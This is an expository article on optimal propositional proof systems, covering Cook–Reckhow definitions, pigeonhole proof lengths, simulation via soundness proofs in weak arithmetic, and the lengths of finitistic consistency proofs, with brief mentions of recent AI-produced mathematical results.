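# Optimal proof systems and whether any single fixed checker can be best

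## Proof systems and what it means for one to be best

In the theory of computation, a proof system is a fixed, fast procedure that checks whether a supposed proof of a statement is correct. Many such systems exist for the same statements, and some allow much shorter proofs than others. A proof system is optimal if its shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those in any other system. This means that if another system has a proof of m symbols, the optimal system has a proof of the same statement with at most m^c symbols, where the exponent c may depend on the other system but not on the statement. Does an optimal system exist? If so, people could use one proof checker forever, and no checker invented later would shorten proofs more than polynomially.

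Krajíček and Pudlák (1989) posed the question for propositional logic in *Propositional Proof Systems, the Consistency of First Order Theories and the Complexity of Computations*. They proved it equivalent to a question about short proofs of consistency and conjectured that the answer is no. Nobody has settled it since. AI systems have recently solved many old problems in neighbouring fields, but *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results an OpenAI model had produced by early October 2026, lists no title on this question.

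### Tautologies, P, NP and coNP

A propositional formula combines true-or-false variables using "and", "or" and "not". It is a tautology if it is true for every setting of the variables, as p ∨ ¬p is. TAUT is the set of all tautologies. Questions about finite objects of a given size, such as whether two graphs are really different or whether a circuit ever outputs 1, can often be translated into questions about whether some formula is a tautology.

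Complexity theorists classify yes-or-no problems by how the work grows with the length n of the input. P is the class of problems that some program solves in polynomial time, or within about n^c steps for a fixed c. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short certificates, which are strings of polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time. "Is this formula *not* a tautology?" is in NP because an assignment that makes the formula false is a certificate. coNP consists of the complements of NP problems, so it contains TAUT. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that TAUT is as hard as anything in coNP, because a polynomial-time program can translate every other coNP problem into it.

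A short certificate that a formula *is* a tautology would presumably be a proof, but what it would look like depends on what counts as a proof.

### The definition

The answer that the field still uses comes from Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*. A proof system for TAUT is a function f from strings to strings with two properties:

- some program computes f in polynomial time;
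- the range of f is exactly TAUT.

If f(w) = A, then w is a proof of A. To express a textbook calculus in this form, let f(w) be the last line of w if w is a correct derivation, and a fixed tautology such as p ∨ ¬p otherwise. Equivalently, a proof system can be a checker that takes a formula and a candidate proof and answers yes or no, which is the form Krajíček and Pudlák used.

This definition does not require axioms or rules of inference, so it covers many systems that no logician would call a calculus. Writing out the whole truth table of a formula is a proof system. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is also one if a proof of A is any set-theoretic derivation of the sentence "A is a tautology" and set theory proves no false sentences of that kind. *The Cook-Reckhow definition* (Krajíček, 2019) gives an algebraic example. The clause "p or not q or r" becomes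 the equation (1 − p)·q·(1 − r) = 0, further equations force every variable to be 0 or 1, and a calculation that ends in 1 = 0 proves that the clauses cannot all hold.

A checker can fall short in three ways. It can be unsound, and accept a proof of something false. It can be incomplete, so that some true statement has no proof of any length; Gödel showed in 1931 that every consistent theory of arithmetic with a checkable list of axioms has this defect. Or it can be sound and complete but have only hopelessly long proofs of some truths. Requiring the range to be *exactly* TAUT rules out unsoundness and incompleteness. Completeness is easy to achieve here, since a truth table can prove any tautology, though the table may be very long. The question of a best system is therefore only about proof length. Even if no optimal system exists, a fixed checker is still sound, and every tautology still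 has a proof in it.

### How short could proofs be?

A proof system is polynomially bounded if, for some fixed c, every tautology of length n has a proof of length at most n^c. Cook and Reckhow called such a system "super" in a 1974 precursor, *On the Lengths of Proofs in the Propositional Calculus*. Their theorem, which takes a few lines to prove, is that a polynomially bounded system exists if and only if NP = coNP.

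Suppose f is polynomially bounded. Then TAUT is in NP, because a short w with f(w) = A is a certificate for A. Every problem in coNP reduces to TAUT in polynomial time, so coNP is contained in NP. Taking complements shows that NP is also contained in coNP, so the two classes are equal.

Now suppose NP = coNP. Since TAUT is in coNP, it is also in NP, so there is a polynomial-time program M such that A is a tautology exactly when M accepts (A, w) for some w of polynomial length. Define f(A, w) = A if M accepts (A, w), and p ∨ ¬p otherwise. Then f runs in polynomial time, its range is TAUT, and every tautology has a short proof.

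Most researchers expect that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that no proof system is polynomially bounded. Proving that NP ≠ coNP would also prove P ≠ NP, because a program that decides a problem also decides its complement, so P = NP would imply NP = coNP. P versus NP was still open on 24 November 2026, when Aaronson (2026), a complexity theorist, discussed in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, that Anthropic and OpenAI had released the day before. He put the odds that P and NP differ at 96%.

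### Eleven pigeons and ten holes

The pigeonhole principle shows how much the choice of checker can matter. The principle is that n + 1 pigeons cannot fit in n holes with at most one pigeon per hole. Cook and Reckhow turned it into a family of tautologies, one for each n.

For n = 10, there are 11 × 10 = 110 variables P(i, j), each standing for "pigeon i sits in hole j". Eleven clauses, one per pigeon, require each pigeon to sit in some hole. Another 10 × 55 = 550 clauses, one for each hole and each pair of pigeons, rule out the two sharing that hole. The 561 clauses cannot all be true, so the negation of their conjunction is a tautology.

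Its truth table has 2^110 rows, about 1.3 × 10^33. A machine that checked a billion billion rows a second would take about 41 million years to check them all.

Resolution, the calculus underlying most modern satisfiability solvers, has a single rule, which infers "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". To prove a tautology, one starts from the clauses of its negation and derives the empty clause, which is a contradiction. For the pigeonhole tautology, this takes far fewer steps than the truth table. For every set T of k holes, consider the clause "some pigeon numbered above k sits in T". It must hold because n + 1 − k pigeons have numbers above k and only n − k holes lie outside T. If T contains all n holes, the clause is one of the premises (the last pigeon sits somewhere). If T is empty, it is the empty clause. The proof works down from the largest set to the empty one, deriving each clause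 from the clauses for sets one hole larger in (n − k)(n − k + 1) steps. Summed over all sets T, this comes to n(n + 3)·2^(n−2) steps, which is 33,280 for ten holes, a number a computer can do easily, and about 3 × 10^33 for a hundred.

Haken (1985), in *The intractability of resolution*, proved that the shortest resolution proofs of these formulas grow exponentially.

Frege systems are the ordinary calculi of logic textbooks, with finitely many axiom schemes and rules, and with arbitrary formulas as lines. Extended Frege, or EF, adds one liberty: a proof may at any point introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for a formula. Cook and Reckhow used that liberty to write down the familiar proof by induction. Suppose eleven pigeons do sit in ten holes, one to a hole. Take away pigeon 11 and hole 10, and if another pigeon was sitting in hole 10, move it to the hole that pigeon 11 has left.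 Now ten pigeons sit in nine holes, still one to a hole. After nine such rounds two pigeons sit in one hole, which is absurd. In EF the first round introduces the abbreviations

Q(i, j) ≡ P(i, j) ∨ (P(i, 10) ∧ P(11, j)),

meaning "pigeon i sits in hole j after the move". There are 90 of them in the first round and 330 in all nine, and the length of the whole proof grows only like n^5.

Without abbreviations, one has to write the formulas out. The right-hand side above contains three variables, so each round triples the length. After nine rounds, a single Q has become a formula with 3^9 = 19,683 occurrences of variables, and with a hundred holes the count has 48 digits. This growth comes from the particular proof, not from Frege systems. Krajíček recounts that Samuel Buss found a different argument in 1987, which formalizes counting and gives Frege proofs of polynomial length without abbreviations.

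The 33,280 steps for ten holes show that "exponential" and "polynomial" describe growth, which may become apparent only at large sizes. Cook and Reckhow wrote in 1979 that the best known upper bound on proof length was exponential in every proof system. That changed in October 2026, when OpenAI's model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments of formulas with clauses of bounded size in subexponential time. General formulas translate into that form with little increase in length, and a record of the algorithm's run can serve as a proof, so tautologies now have proofs of subexponential length. But the computer scientist Stefan Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), calculated that the algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Optimality is also asymptotic, so an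 optimal checker could, in principle, do worse than its rivals on every formula that anyone will ever write down.

### Simulation and optimality

A system P simulates a system Q if there is a fixed c such that, whenever Q has a proof of A of length m > 1, P has a proof of A of length at most m^c. If a polynomial-time program can also turn each Q-proof into such a P-proof, then P p-simulates Q. With simulation alone, someone who has a Q-proof knows that a reasonably short P-proof exists but may have no feasible way to find it.

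Any two Frege systems with the same connectives p-simulate each other, because each rule of one system is a valid inference that the other can derive in a fixed number of lines. To translate a proof, we replace each use of a rule with a copy of its derivation.

Resolution does not simulate EF, because the pigeonhole formulas have EF proofs of length about n^5 but, by Haken's theorem, no resolution proofs of polynomial length. Buss and Turán (1988), in *Resolution proofs of generalized pigeonhole principles*, showed that resolution does not even p-simulate constant-depth Frege systems. These systems are weaker than EF, and their formulas can nest "and" and "or" only to a fixed depth.

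A proof system is optimal if it simulates every proof system for TAUT, and p-optimal if it p-simulates every one. Most of the difficulty comes from the requirement to simulate every system, including those nobody has thought of yet and any polynomial-time function whose range happens to be TAUT, whether or not anybody can prove that it is. Set theory can also serve as a proof system, and in 1974 Cook and Reckhow thought it "reasonable to guess" that the textbook calculi cannot simulate it.

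### What remains possible

Each of the three kinds of ideal system (polynomially bounded, p-optimal, optimal) may or may not exist, which gives eight combinations. Three are impossible because a system of either of the first two kinds is also optimal. A p-optimal system is optimal by definition. A polynomially bounded system is optimal because its proof of A is at most polynomially longer than A, and no other system's proof of A can be much shorter than A, since that system's checker has to print A in time polynomial in the length of the proof. Krajíček lists the remaining five combinations.

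| Polynomially bounded system | p-optimal system | Optimal system | What it would mean for someone choosing a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| exists | exists | exists | One checker is enough. Every tautology has a short proof in it, and a program can translate proofs from any other system. |
| exists | none | exists | One checker has short proofs of everything, but they may be hard to find, and working in other systems may help. |
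| none | exists | exists | Some tautologies have no short proofs anywhere. The best checker still loses at most a polynomial, and a program can translate rivals' proofs into it. |
| none | none | exists | One checker loses at most a polynomial in length, but there may be no efficient way to carry over a proof found elsewhere. |
| none | none | none | Whichever checker one fixes, some rival has proofs of certain tautologies that are shorter by more than any polynomial. |

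In the last row, switching to the rival does not help for long, because the rival also has a rival. Krajíček considers this row the most likely and says most researchers doubt that any of the three kinds exists.

That is a judgement about every possible checker, and the proved results cover only weak ones. They rule out resolution and Frege systems with formulas of constant depth. To rule out the ordinary Frege system, a calculus taught in first courses in logic, someone would have to exhibit another system and a family of tautologies whose shortest Frege proofs are more than polynomially longer than their proofs in that other system. Nobody has done this. As far as anyone has proved, the ordinary Frege system could be the ideal checker in any of the first four rows, including the two in which that checker has short proofs of every tautology.

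## 1975–1985: When one proof system can do another's work

Frege systems p-simulate each other because each can reproduce the other's rules. This method fails when two systems' rules don't correspond. For example, a calculation with polynomials has no line-by-line counterpart in a textbook calculus. In 1975 Stephen Cook found a different method. Anyone who can prove that system Q proves only tautologies can use Q's proofs without translating their reasoning. The method is easiest to follow for theories, so it helps to turn a theory into a proof system first.

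### From a theory to a proof system

Let T be a consistent theory whose axioms a fast program can recognize. Formulas can be coded as numbers, so the language of arithmetic has a formula Taut(x) that means "x is a tautology". Krajíček and Pudlák define a proof system P(T) in which a proof of a formula t is a derivation of the sentence Taut(t) from the axioms of T. The set-theoretic checker mentioned earlier has this form.

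P(T) is complete because Taut(t) is a claim about finitely many assignments, which even a very weak arithmetic can prove by checking them one by one. It is also sound. If t is not a tautology, some assignment makes it false, and T can prove this by a short calculation. T would then be inconsistent if it also proved Taut(t).

This argument requires T to be consistent, but T's axioms need not be true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. We can therefore add the false axiom "T is inconsistent" to T without creating a contradiction, and the resulting theory is still a sound checker of tautologies.

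*Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (Pudlák, 2020) gives an equivalent definition that does not need Taut. It replaces each variable pᵢ with an equation xᵢ = y and requires T to prove the resulting formula for all values of the xᵢ and y. For example, the tautology p ∨ ¬p becomes "for all x and y, x = y or x ≠ y".

Krajíček and Pudlák also require a checker to run in linear time. Checking a derivation may take longer than that, so they pad it. Suppose checking a derivation of m symbols takes m³ steps. A proof in P(T) is then the derivation followed by m³ zeros, which makes the checking time proportional to the length of the whole string. A derivation of 1,000 symbols needs a billion zeros, which is impractical but only a polynomial increase in length. Because every checker runs in linear time, one program can take any checker P, a proof and a formula, and decide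 in polynomial time whether P accepts. If every checker had its own exponent, no single polynomial would bound the program's running time.

### Trusting a proof instead of translating it

The soundness statement of a proof system Q is the sentence "for all strings w and A, if w is a Q-proof of A, then A is a tautology". If T proves this sentence, then P(T) p-simulates Q. Given a Q-proof w of A, a program can build the P(T)-proof like this:

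1. Run Q's checker on w and A, and record each step. There are polynomially many.
2. Turn the record into a T-derivation of "w is a Q-proof of A". Each step of the computation follows from earlier ones by elementary arithmetic, so the derivation has polynomial length.
3. Copy in T's proof of the soundness statement. Its length is the same for every w.
4. Apply the soundness statement to w and A, and conclude Taut(A).

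The program does not use the meaning of A or the reason w proves it. The lengths stay polynomial partly because T has a binary-style notation for numbers. In this notation, the name of a string of m symbols has about m symbols, whereas a name of the form 1 + 1 + 1 + … could have about 2^m.

The contrapositive of this result is that T cannot prove Q sound if some tautologies have proofs in Q that are shorter than those in P(T) by more than any polynomial. If T is set theory, the soundness of such a Q does not follow from the usual axioms of mathematics, so anyone who adopts Q needs some other reason to trust it.

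The converse is false. T cannot prove that P(T) is sound. If T were inconsistent, it would prove that p ∧ ¬p is a tautology, and P(T) would be unsound. A proof in T that P(T) is sound would therefore also prove that T is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. But P(T) simulates itself, so a system that T cannot prove sound may still have no advantage over P(T).

### Extended resolution and weak arithmetic

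Cook's *Feasibly Constructive Proofs and the Propositional Calculus* gives the original version of this argument, for a much weaker theory. Cook was partly interested in constructive mathematics, where a proof of "for every x, A(x)" provides a method for proving each instance. But the proof of an instance may have more symbols than the universe has electrons, so Cook designed a theory, PV, in which this cannot happen. Its statements are equations between polynomial-time functions. Whenever PV proves f(x) = g(x), the proof yields a uniform method for verifying the equation at any number, in time polynomial in its number of digits.

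Samuel Buss later introduced S¹₂, a first-order theory that matches PV in strength for these purposes. Its induction applies only to properties A in NP, and from A(0) and "A(x) implies A(x + 1)" it proves only that A holds for the binary *length* of every number. For a number with 1,000 binary digits, this takes 1,000 steps of induction, whereas ordinary induction might take 2^1000.

Extended resolution is resolution with abbreviations, and it has the same power as EF. Krajíček and Pudlák combine the results of Cook and Buss into a theorem with two parts:

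- S¹₂ proves that extended resolution is sound.
- If S¹₂ proves that a system Q is sound, then extended resolution p-simulates Q, and S¹₂ proves that the translation works.

The general argument would only have shown that P(S¹₂) simulates Q. This theorem shows that a simple propositional calculus already does.

Krajíček (2003), in *Proof complexity and arithmetic*, proves that EF is sound, using a theory closely related to S¹₂. The proof starts with an EF-proof and any assignment to the variables of the formula it proves, and uses the property "some choice of values for the abbreviations makes the first u lines true". This property is in NP because the choice of values is a short certificate. It holds for u = 1, and if it holds for u, it holds for u + 1, since a new abbreviation takes the value of the formula it stands for. Induction up to the number of lines shows that the last line is true.

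The second part of the theorem requires stating Q's soundness in propositional logic. For each length m, there is a formula with variables for the bits of a proof w, a formula A and an assignment a. It expresses "if w is a Q-proof of A, then a makes A true", and its size is polynomial in m. If S¹₂ proves the general soundness statement, a program can convert that one proof into polynomial-length EF-proofs of all these formulas. An induction becomes a chain of implications, one for each step. Where the arithmetic proof includes a statement that a string exists, the EF-proof defines the string's bits with abbreviations.

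Given a Q-proof w of A, EF substitutes the actual bits of w and A and keeps the bits of a as variables. It verifies by direct calculation that Q's checker accepts, which leaves "a makes A true". From this it derives A, working through A one connective at a time.

Only the step that supplies short EF-proofs of the soundness formulas depends on S¹₂. The other steps work for every proof system Q, so EF with Q's soundness formulas added as axioms p-simulates Q. If some system beats EF, then EF has no polynomial-length proofs of that system's soundness formulas.

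The same argument gives lower bounds on the running time of satisfiability solvers, which look for an assignment that makes a formula true and report when none exists. Krajíček's *A note on SAT algorithms and proof complexity* treats a solver's failed search on ¬A as a proof of A. Suppose a proof system P has polynomial-length proofs of the solver's soundness formulas and can carry out a few routine steps, such as substituting truth values and applying modus ponens. If the shortest P-proof of A has length ℓ, the solver needs at least about ℓ^ε steps on ¬A, for some fixed ε > 0. Constant-depth Frege systems have short proofs of soundness for solvers that use the common improvements to backtracking search. Researchers have proved exponential lower bounds on proof length in these systems, so all those solvers need exponential time on some formulas.

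### Could extended resolution be the best system?

Krajíček and Pudlák conclude that it is consistent with S¹₂, "in a certain sense", that extended resolution is p-optimal. Someone could try to refute p-optimality inside S¹₂ by naming a system Q and proving both that Q is sound and that no polynomial-time program translates its proofs into extended resolution. But if S¹₂ proves that Q is sound, it also proves that such a translation exists, so the refutation could succeed only if S¹₂ were inconsistent. The result is schematic, covering one named system at a time, so it does not show that S¹₂ is consistent with the single sentence "extended resolution p-simulates every proof system".

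This is weak evidence that extended resolution is p-optimal. S¹₂ can formalize a good deal of complexity theory, but stronger theories can prove the soundness of some systems that S¹₂ cannot prove sound, and any of these systems might beat extended resolution. The theorem implies that any system that does beat it must be one that S¹₂ cannot prove sound.

It also connects lower bounds on proof length to what S¹₂ can prove about NP and coNP, a connection that Alex Wilkie had found earlier in a slightly different form. If S¹₂ proved NP = coNP, it would prove that a formula is a tautology exactly when it has a certain kind of short certificate. These certificates would form a proof system that S¹₂ proves sound, so extended resolution would simulate it and have polynomial-length proofs of all tautologies. Showing that some tautologies lack such proofs would therefore show that S¹₂ does not prove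 NP = coNP.

### Dowd's refutation of a conjecture

A substitution Frege system (SF) is a Frege system that may also infer any formula obtained by replacing the variables of an already proved formula with other formulas. Cook and Reckhow showed that SF simulates EF and conjectured that EF does not simulate SF.

The conjecture was plausible. Suppose an SF-proof derives A₁, uses two different instances of A₁ to derive A₂, uses two instances of A₂ to derive A₃, and so on. SF derives each formula once. A direct translation has to derive each instance separately, so the number of copies doubles at each step. To derive A₃₁, it needs 2^30 copies of the derivation of A₁, which is more than a billion.

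Martin Dowd disproved the conjecture in a 1985 preprint by observing that PV proves that SF is sound. The preprint stated the result without a proof, and Krajíček and Pudlák supplied one for S¹₂. Let σ be a substitution and τ an assignment, and let τ′ be the assignment that gives each variable p the truth value of σ(p) under τ. Checking each connective shows that σ(A) has the same value under τ as A has under τ′, so the substitution rule turns tautologies into tautologies. Induction on the number of lines then shows that every line of an SF-proof is a tautology. Being a tautology is a coNP property, but S¹₂ also proves this kind of induction for coNP properties. S¹₂ therefore proves that SF is sound, and by the theorem of Cook and Buss, EF p-simulates SF.

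This proof settles the question without showing what the EF-proofs look like, but Krajíček and Pudlák also found an explicit translation. Suppose the SF-proof has lines φ₁, …, φₙ and uses only axioms, modus ponens and substitution. Each line gets its own copy of the variables, except the last, which keeps the original ones. Let ψᵢ be line i written in its own variables. EF uses abbreviations to define the variables of line i. They pick out the first later line ψⱼ that is false and take the values at which φᵢ would have to be true for ψⱼ to follow. If φⱼ came from a substitution, these are the values of the substituted formulas. If it came from modus ponens, they are the values of line j's own variables.

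EF then proves ψ₁, ψ₂, and so on in order. Suppose it has proved all the lines before ψⱼ, but ψⱼ is false. Then ψⱼ is the first false line, so the earlier lines are true at exactly the values from which ψⱼ follows. This makes ψⱼ true, a contradiction. The last line, ψₙ, is the formula the SF-proof proves. EF avoids the doubling because it derives each line for only one set of values.

### The strong and weak proof systems of a theory

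A theory can thus have two natural proof systems. Pudlák calls P(T) the *strong* proof system of T. The *weak* proof system of T is the strongest one that T proves sound, meaning that it p-simulates every other system T proves sound. For S¹₂ the weak system is EF. If we add to S¹₂ a true axiom of the form "every string passes this polynomial-time test", the weak system becomes EF plus the propositional versions of that axiom. Some theories may have no weak system, because the systems they prove sound may not include a strongest one.

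The strong system always p-simulates the weak one because T proves that the weak one is sound. T does not prove the same of the strong system. Pudlák conjectures that the strong system is strictly stronger whenever the weak one exists, but nobody has proved this.

The case of S¹₂ suggests how large the gap might be. Krajíček defined a way to strengthen any system P by allowing *implicit* proofs. An implicit proof consists of a circuit that computes the symbols of a P-proof, which may be exponentially long, and an ordinary P-proof that the circuit is correct. Applying this construction once to EF gives a system that simulates the full calculus of propositional formulas with "for all" and "there exists", which researchers believe EF cannot do. Pudlák shows that P(S¹₂) simulates every system obtained from EF by repeating the construction finitely many times, and conjectures that a suitable union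 of these systems is equivalent to P(S¹₂).

P(S¹₂) can simulate even some systems that S¹₂ does not prove sound. For such a system, S¹₂ can define an initial segment of the numbers, closed under addition and multiplication, and prove that the system makes no errors on strings whose codes lie in that segment. S¹₂ also has, for each string, a short proof that its code lies in the segment. A proof of soundness in T is therefore enough for P(T) to simulate a system, but not always necessary.

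Gödel's theorem also limits what T can prove about the length of proofs in P(T). If T were inconsistent, every formula would have a P(T)-proof of about its own length, because anything follows from a contradiction. Any proof that some family of tautologies needs P(T)-proofs of more than linear length would therefore show that T is consistent, so Pudlák concludes that T cannot prove this for any family.

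If an optimal proof system exists, then the strong system P(T) of some theory T is also optimal, so the search can be limited to strong systems. For any proof system Q, adding the statement that Q is sound to a basic arithmetic gives a theory whose strong system p-simulates Q. *A hierarchy of propositional proof systems* (Pudlák 2022) describes this by calling the strong systems cofinal among all proof systems.

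Adding the axiom "T is consistent" to T gives a theory that proves P(T) sound. If T consists of S¹₂ and one suitable true axiom, P(T) is equivalent to the weak system of this larger theory. One half of the equivalence follows from the simulation argument. The other half requires T itself to have, for each n, a proof of length polynomial in n that no T-proof of length n or less ends in a contradiction. The existence of such proofs seems to conflict with Gödel's theorem.

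## 1979–1987: Proving that a theory has no short contradiction

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent theory T cannot prove that no T-proof, of any length, ends in a contradiction. The *finitistic consistency statement* Con_S(n), however, covers only proofs of limited length. For a theory S and a number n, it is the sentence "no proof of length at most n derives a contradiction from S". Only finitely many strings are that short, so if S is consistent, T can prove Con_S(n) by checking that none of them is an S-proof of a contradiction. This works even if S is far stronger than T, because checking a string takes only elementary arithmetic. The question is how long T's shortest proof of Con_S(n) is.

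When n = 1,000,000, n has 20 binary digits, and the rest of the sentence Con_S(n) is the same for every n. If proofs are strings of zeros and ones, there are about 2^1,000,000 strings to check, a number with 301,030 decimal digits. A proof of a million symbols, or even a million cubed, would be tiny by comparison, but it would still be exponentially longer than the statement it proves, because the statement's length grows only like log n.

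In an unpublished 1979 manuscript, the logician Harvey Friedman raised the question for S = T, asking whether T has proofs of Con_T(n) whose length is polynomial in n. Friedman proved a lower bound, and Pudlák showed in 1986 that many theories do have such proofs, although analogy with Gödel's theorem would suggest otherwise. *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) lists the results of these years. The last column below ignores constant factors.

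| Year | Shortest T-proof of Con_T(n) | For n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | at least n^(1/4) | 32 symbols |
| 1986 | at most n^c, for some c | 10^18 symbols if c = 3 |
| 1987 | at least n/(log n)² | 2,500 symbols |
| 1987 | at most proportional to n | 1,000,000 symbols |

Friedman's 32 symbols are hardly more than the number's 20 binary digits, but the gap grows quickly. For n = 2^100, the number has 101 binary digits and n^(1/4) is over 33 million.

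Pudlák's two 1987 bounds apply to a version of first-order logic with an extra rule, due to Barkley Rosser. Once it has been proved that something with property φ exists, the rule allows us to name it c and write φ(c). Pudlák writes in *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998) that the rule seems to shorten some proofs, but that nobody has proved that it does.

### Gödel's argument with a length limit

Friedman (2017) revisited the lower bound in *Goedel's Second*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics. The argument relies on the fact that if T proves a sentence A in m symbols, then T can also prove, in not many more symbols, that it has such a proof. Suppose m² symbols are enough.

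For each n, Gödel's diagonal construction gives a sentence D that T proves equivalent to "T has no proof of D with √n or fewer symbols".

Suppose T had such a proof of D. From D and the equivalence, T could derive in a few more symbols that no such proof exists. T could also prove, in at most (√n)² = n symbols, that one does exist, by checking the proof of D. Together these would form a contradiction in T of about n symbols, which is impossible because T is consistent. D is therefore true, and every proof of it has more than √n symbols.

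Formalizing the same reasoning in T, with Con_T(n) as an assumption, gives a T-proof of "if Con_T(n), then D" whose length is polynomial in log n. If Con_T(n) had a proof much shorter than √n, combining it with the proof of this implication would give a proof of D with fewer than √n symbols, which is impossible.

The 1979 manuscript used the verification step twice. Each use squares the length, so two uses give a fourth power and hence the exponent 1/4. Using the step once gives 1/2. Friedman now thinks that squaring was too pessimistic, and that verifying a proof of m symbols takes about m symbols, perhaps times a logarithmic factor. This fits Pudlák's 1987 bound, which is also within a logarithmic factor of n.

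Pudlák (2016) points out in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* that Gödel's theorem follows from any lower bound of the form n^ε, with ε > 0, on the length of T's proofs of Con_T(n). If T proved "for all n, Con_T(n)", substituting a particular n would give a proof of Con_T(n) with about log n symbols. For large n, this is shorter than the bound allows.

### Truth definitions for short formulas

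The obvious way to prove a theory T consistent is to show that its axioms are true, that its rules preserve truth, and that "0 = 1" is not true. T cannot do this for itself because, by a theorem of Alfred Tarski, no formula in T's language defines truth for all sentences of that language. But a proof of n symbols contains only formulas with at most n symbols, and T can define truth for these.

The definition proceeds by depth, which measures how deeply a formula nests its connectives and quantifiers. T can extend a definition of truth for formulas of depth d to formulas of depth d + 1. "A and B" is true if A and B are both true, and "for all x, A" is true if A is true for every value of x. If each definition contained several copies of the previous one, the length would grow exponentially with depth. Pudlák's definitions avoid this, and both the definitions and T's proofs of their basic properties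 have length polynomial in d.

For a fixed n, let ψ(x) be the statement "every formula in every T-proof of at most x symbols and depth at most n is true", using the truth definition for depth n. T proves ψ(0). It also proves that ψ(x) implies ψ(x + 1), because each line of a proof either is an axiom, and so true, or follows by a rule from earlier lines. T then derives ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on up to ψ(n). Since "0 = 1" is false under the definition, ψ(n) implies that no T-proof of n symbols or fewer contains it. For n = 1,000,000, the proof takes a million steps of polynomial length instead of a check of 2^1,000,000 strings.

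This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem. Each n requires its own truth definition, and the definitions get longer as n grows, so the separate proofs do not combine into one proof in T for all n.

*The Lengths of Proofs* explains three savings that reduce the length from polynomial to linear. First, with careful counting, the truth definition for depth d and the proofs of its properties take only about d² symbols. Second, if T has an n-symbol proof of a contradiction, it also has one of depth about √n, so the truth definition is needed only up to that depth, which takes about n symbols. Third, T can define a smaller initial segment of the numbers on which ψ holds and which is closed under addition and multiplication. T can then prove that n lies in this segment from n's binary digits, without counting up to n. This takes about (log n)² symbols, or about 400 when n is a million.

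The linear bound requires T to have finitely many axioms and to be able to code finite sequences of its objects, which even weak theories of arithmetic can do. Pudlák also proved a polynomial bound for Peano arithmetic and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, which have infinitely many axioms that follow a few fixed patterns.

### When the other theory is stronger

If T proves that S is consistent, then Con_S(n) is a special case of that theorem. For example, set theory proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so it can prove that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction of a million symbols with a proof almost as short as the one for ten symbols.

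The difficult case is a theory S stronger than T, such as set theory when T is a weak arithmetic. Truth definitions do not help here because T cannot prove that all the axioms of S are true. Krajíček sees no method other than listing all the strings, which gives proofs of length 2^O(n). But nobody has shown that T needs such long proofs. Pudlák believes that for every T there is a consistent S for which T has no polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n), and notes that proving this would also prove P ≠ NP.

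If someone proved that statement, Pudlák would call it the finite version of Gödel's theorem, because what matters about Gödel's theorem is its consequence that no single theory can prove the consistency of all the others. A proof of T's consistency in T itself would be worthless to anyone who doubted T.

A stronger S does not always make Con_S(n) hard to prove. *Polynomial Consistency Proofs* (Freund 2018) gives two examples. Pavel Hrubeš used a self-referential sentence to construct a theory T and a proper extension S for which T has polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n). Anton Freund and Fedor Pakhomov found a more natural example, in which T is Peano arithmetic and S adds a "slow" consistency statement, a weakened form of "Peano arithmetic is consistent". No one knows whether T can have polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n) when S instead adds the full statement that T is consistent.

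Two theories can also prove the same things but need proofs of very different lengths. Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB) adds classes to Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) but proves no new statements about sets. Let m be a tower of k twos, so that for k = 5 it is 2^65536. Pudlák showed in 1986 that GB proves "ZF has no contradiction of length m" in a number of symbols polynomial in k, whereas ZF needs at least m^ε symbols for some constant ε > 0. This gap does not settle anything about optimal proof systems, because a propositional formula that expresses the same statement needs variables for the m symbols of a possible proof, which makes the formula itself longer than m.

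If hard cases exist, the polynomial upper bound for Con_T(n) cannot hold for every theory T. Krajíček's 2003 lecture notes state the bound for all consistent theories that contain a certain weak arithmetic and whose axioms a fast program can recognize. Pudlák, following a suggestion by Pakhomov, found an argument that this is too general. Suppose T has no polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n). Let T′ be T with the added axiom "N is not an S-proof of a contradiction" for every string N. T already proves each of these axioms in length polynomial in the length of N, so T′ has the same theorems as T and shortens proofs at most polynomially. But a contradiction in S would contradict one of the new axioms, and so would give a contradiction in T′ that is at most polynomially longer. If T′ had polynomial-length proofs of Con_T′(n), it would therefore have polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n), and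 so would T, contrary to the assumption.

### A bounded form of Hilbert's programme

In the 1920s David Hilbert proposed to secure mathematics by using elementary reasoning about finite objects to prove that theories about infinite sets never lead to a contradiction. Gödel's theorem is the standard reason for thinking this cannot be done. It shows that a theory limited to such reasoning cannot prove even its own consistency, let alone that of set theory.

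Suppose, however, that one fixed theory T had polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n) for every consistent S. Krajíček and Pudlák remark that if T were a reasonable theory, such as a fragment of Peano arithmetic, and the polynomial were small, this would realize Hilbert's programme in a modified, finitistic sense. Mathematicians could choose an n larger than the length of any proof they expected to write, say 10^12 symbols. Whenever someone proposed a new theory S, a T-proof of Con_S(n) would guarantee that they would never derive a contradiction from S. A T-proof of length 10n would have ten trillion symbols, which a computer can store and check, but one of length n³ would have 10^36 symbols, too many for anyone to use.

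The lower bounds limit how far such a guarantee could reach. If S includes the axioms of T, a T-proof of Con_S(n) is also an S-proof, so it cannot be much shorter than n. Timothy Chow asked how long a proof would have to be to show that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction of fewer than 2^1000 symbols. Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, replied by citing Pudlák's 1987 bound, n/(log n)². If we ignore constant factors, this is about 2^980 symbols, so nobody could write down such a proof in Peano arithmetic or any weaker theory.

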